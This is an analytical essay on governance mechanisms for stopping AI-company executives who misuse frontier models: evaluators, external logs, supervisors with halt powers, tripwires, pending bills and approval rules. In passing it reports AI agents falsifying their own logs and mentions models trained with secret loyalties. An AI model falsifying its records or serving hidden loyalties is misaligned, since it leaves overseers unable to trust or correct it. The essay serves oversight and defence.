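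*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too thinly staffed, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Funding looks like less of a problem, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The objection about authority matters most for the engineer, because executives could end the access the day an evaluator asked an awkward question. A contract could require the company to tell the board and a regulator whenever it cuts off an evaluator, so that the cutoff would serve as a warning.

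Evaluators could also leak secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Working on Anthropic's equipment reduces this risk, but the executives might be able to see from its logs which files the evaluators open. European officials can have a provider switch off that logging, while a private evaluator would have to negotiate to get it switched off.

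### Records the executives can't edit

Evaluators can only check what the company has recorded. A developer could log each time its leaders use its most capable models, including who used which model, when, with how much computing power and with which safeguards switched off. The logging system would immediately send a copy of each entry to a custodian outside the company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that another system record AI agents' activity, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs. Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a separate log of leaders' AI use, so for now a developer would have to keep one voluntarily.

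Executives discuss lawsuits, staff and possible mergers with these models, so the custodian should not be free to read everything. It could keep the content encrypted and open it only for a court or for two outside directors. Records of who used which model, when, and whether safeguards were on would still be useful. If they showed that three people had used an unreleased model without safeguards every night for a month, a director would know to ask about it.

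Software that tried to judge intent would often raise false alarms. If 20 executives each made 50 requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one innocent request in 1,000, it would raise about one false alarm a day, even at a company that never had a real plot. An alarm like that can justify a phone call from the custodian but not switching off a model.

Executives could avoid the log by asking a subordinate to use the model or by running a private copy. Either would probably involve someone else, who could become a witness.

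### What is due by 31 December

The White House accord covers more companies than the evaluators' agreements but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they must also announce a roadmap for technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

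The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord legally binding.

The accused executives may be able to dismiss both the internal team and the auditor, so neither is an ideal recipient for the engineer's warning. The board committee is more promising. If the board also gave it the power to suspend an executive's access to models, it could act within a day. The published deadlines don't require a board to do that.

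### A supervisor who can order a stop

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things his plan leaves out. The bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor has a known sequence of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also act at the end of that sequence, for example by freezing a product.

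They would therefore give each developer a supervising team, paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to order a halt would not report to the chief executive.

Their short list of things the supervisor could stop covers starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed environment. Executives who quietly use an existing model for their own ends do none of these, so the list would need another item, such as suspending named people's access for a few days. The sequence would also need a shortcut for cases where the named senior person is one of the accused.

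No developer has given an outsider this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with a contract, which needs no new law, but they accept that it would bind a developer least when it mattered most. The company could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Unless a supervisor held one of the credentials needed to run the model, they might also have to ask a judge to enforce the contract, which would bring back the delays of a court case.

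A supervisor could also abuse the power, or a government could pressure the supervisor into abusing it. The paper proposes sensible safeguards. An emergency stop would be short, only the independent body could extend it, and the company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, so that they could be reviewed. These rules would limit the damage from a supervisor hostile to the company, but one friendly to its executives could still let the last few days for stopping them pass.

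### Halts agreed in advance

Stock exchanges have removed much of the decision stage from their emergency response. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and nobody first had to decide whether the selling was justified.

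A developer's board could adopt similar triggers while it still trusts everyone. The triggers should be acts that a computer or a clerk can verify, because nobody can measure a leader's intent to entrench themselves. They might include switching off the log of a leader's model use, removing the last independent administrator, or changing the voting rules and the access rules in the same week. Any of these could lead to a 72-hour freeze on further changes and a notice to every director. If the act had an innocent explanation, the freeze would delay a governance change by three days.

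*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) goes further and proposes automatic tripwires that would halt a model's deployment and that no engineer could override. The design is untested, and its tripwires concern the model's safety rather than its owners' behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a fixed rule moves judgement to whoever defines and measures the trigger rather than removing it. Executives who control the software could also change the tripwire before they cross it.

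A stock market rule that China introduced in January 2016 is another warning. It paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Executives who knew the triggers might similarly rush to finish their plan, or stay just below the triggers. Freezing the first suspicious step, when most of the plan was still ahead, would probably help.

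### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What could make a stop faster | What could make it slower |
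|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A power to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards to measure the model against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The same power, and no release of an advanced model without approval | Executives who keep a model internal don't need approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The same power, and government evaluators inside the companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

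The MONITOR Act would work fastest against a release, because the model would stay off the market until officials approved it and any delay would count against the company. But the engineer needs to stop internal use, and for that the power to block matters more. If officials could use that power before hearing the company's objections, they might act in a day. If they had to prove the danger first, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could save them weeks, while officials under the FRONTIER Act might have to argue about what counts as dangerous.

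A power to block dangerous models may also fit this case poorly, because the executives' model might be safe when other people use it. Legislators could solve this by letting the regulator suspend particular people's access instead.

A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, who might be a friend or an enemy of the accused. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep a second authority with its own powers.

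None of this will happen soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but President Trump could veto a bill. Even if legislators introduced the SAFE AI Act that month and the president signed it as quickly as California's governor signed SB 53, most of its measures would not start until about March 2029.

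### Giving everyone else more time

A stop only has to come before the executives finish, so making their plan take 20 days longer helps as much as cutting 20 days from the response, and it helps every recipient at once. In the 30-day misuse case, all five recipients were too late. If the same plan took 50 days, the court would stop it on day 33, the national executive on day 43, the board on day 44 and the attorney general on day 47. Only the federal agency, on day 73, would still be too late.

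It can also be easier for a company to slow its own leaders than to persuade the SEC to work faster. The extra days help most in the open phase of a plan, because days added to the secret phase may pass without anyone noticing the misconduct.

A company could slow the three-day control rewrite by amending its certificate of incorporation to forbid shareholders to act by written consent. The leaders would then have to hold a shareholders' meeting, for which Delaware law requires at least 10 days' notice. If they had documents and were warned on day 1, all five recipients could act by day 9, before the meeting. The leaders couldn't quickly reverse the amendment, because the board would have to approve the reversal first. But a founder with most of the votes would have to agree to the amendment, probably because investors insisted on it.

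Another way to slow leaders down is to require several people to approve sensitive uses of a model, such as running it without safeguards or changing its training. American missile crews similarly need two officers to turn their keys together. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require "two keys" before a developer lets a system act faster than people can respond.

Approval also speeds up detection, because the leaders have to show somebody what they are doing. Suppose three approvers decide independently, and each has a one in three chance of refusing and reporting an improper request. The leaders would then get past all three about 30 percent of the time (two thirds cubed). That chance would be much higher if the chief executive chose the approvers, or if the approvers signed 50 requests a day without reading them. It would help if at least one approver worked for the board.

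Forethought's recommendations would mostly make leaders depend on other people again. Developers would instruct their models not to help anyone seize power, and outside groups would test whether the models obeyed and audit them for secret loyalties. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude already instructs it to refuse help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. Leaders could get around this by using a version trained to comply with every request, so approvals matter most for those versions.

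Forethought also proposes that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. If the directors' lawyers could use the same model as the executives, they might read a year of access logs overnight. Each new user could leak or misuse the model, so outside directors could use a version with safeguards, which would be enough to read logs and compare draft bylaws.

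### A wait before the next model

Amodei (2026) has also proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation with five elements, including this limit, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei opposes a general pause.

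Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed AI "speed limit" for itself, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

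The wait is meant to keep AI development from moving too fast for people to control, not to restrain dishonest executives. It could slow leaders who needed the new model to train a secretly loyal successor, but it would not hinder those who only wanted to use the model to plan a boardroom fight. The next table applies the wait to the six-month preparation case, with a warning on day 157 and no documents, and assumes that the wait delays the plan by its full length.

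| Recipient | Day of the stop | No wait (ends day 180) | 14-day wait (day 194) | 60-day wait (day 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 181 | 1 day late | 13 days early | 59 days early |
| Delaware court | 170 | 10 days early | 24 days early | 70 days early |
| Attorney general | 184 | 4 days late | 10 days early | 56 days early |
| Federal agency | 210 | 30 days late | 16 days late | 30 days early |
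| National executive | 180 | Same day, so too late | 14 days early | 60 days early |

Even two weeks would be enough for every recipient except the federal agency. But leaders who are secretly altering a model's training would hardly respect a waiting period unless outsiders could check the training records. Without that access, the wait would mostly delay honest companies.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is reasonable to raise, because large companies can absorb the cost of audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a limit on the pace of progress might protect whoever is ahead.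 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay in September. One would expect that support if the danger were real, but also if the rules suited the leading companies.

Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity because it has a cost, but it isn't conclusive. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The charge of insincerity is weaker against rules requiring logs of leaders' model use or a second approver chosen by the board, because those rules restrict the people at the top of the largest companies. A law could apply them only to developers above a certain size, and legislators can accept them without accepting the speed limit on AI building AI.

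### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish two numbers for every new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. Each developer would also announce in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. Developers could publish all of this next week without anyone's permission, though no law requires it.

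Suppose a developer builds a new model every 120 days, and one team takes 150 days to review each. The team would finish reviewing the first model 150 days after it was ready, and the fourth model 240 days after it was ready. By then the developer would have built two more models. The paper calls this backlog "review debt".

The numbers would not show that a model was safe, because a review's speed does not determine its quality. Companies could also manipulate the numbers, for instance by starting the building clock late, so the paper proposes that the supervisor eventually keep both clocks. The numbers also measure how well people keep up with the models, which is only indirectly related to how fast anyone could stop an executive.

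Another part of the paper, more useful to the engineer, calls for developers to say whether anyone has used or tested their power to stop while an outsider watched. A board could run that test once a year. A director would receive an invented warning about the chief executive, and an observer would time how long the board took to meet, find an administrator and suspend the chief executive's access to the most capable model. If the drill took nine days, the directors would know they could not stop a plan with eight days left, and could see which step took longest.
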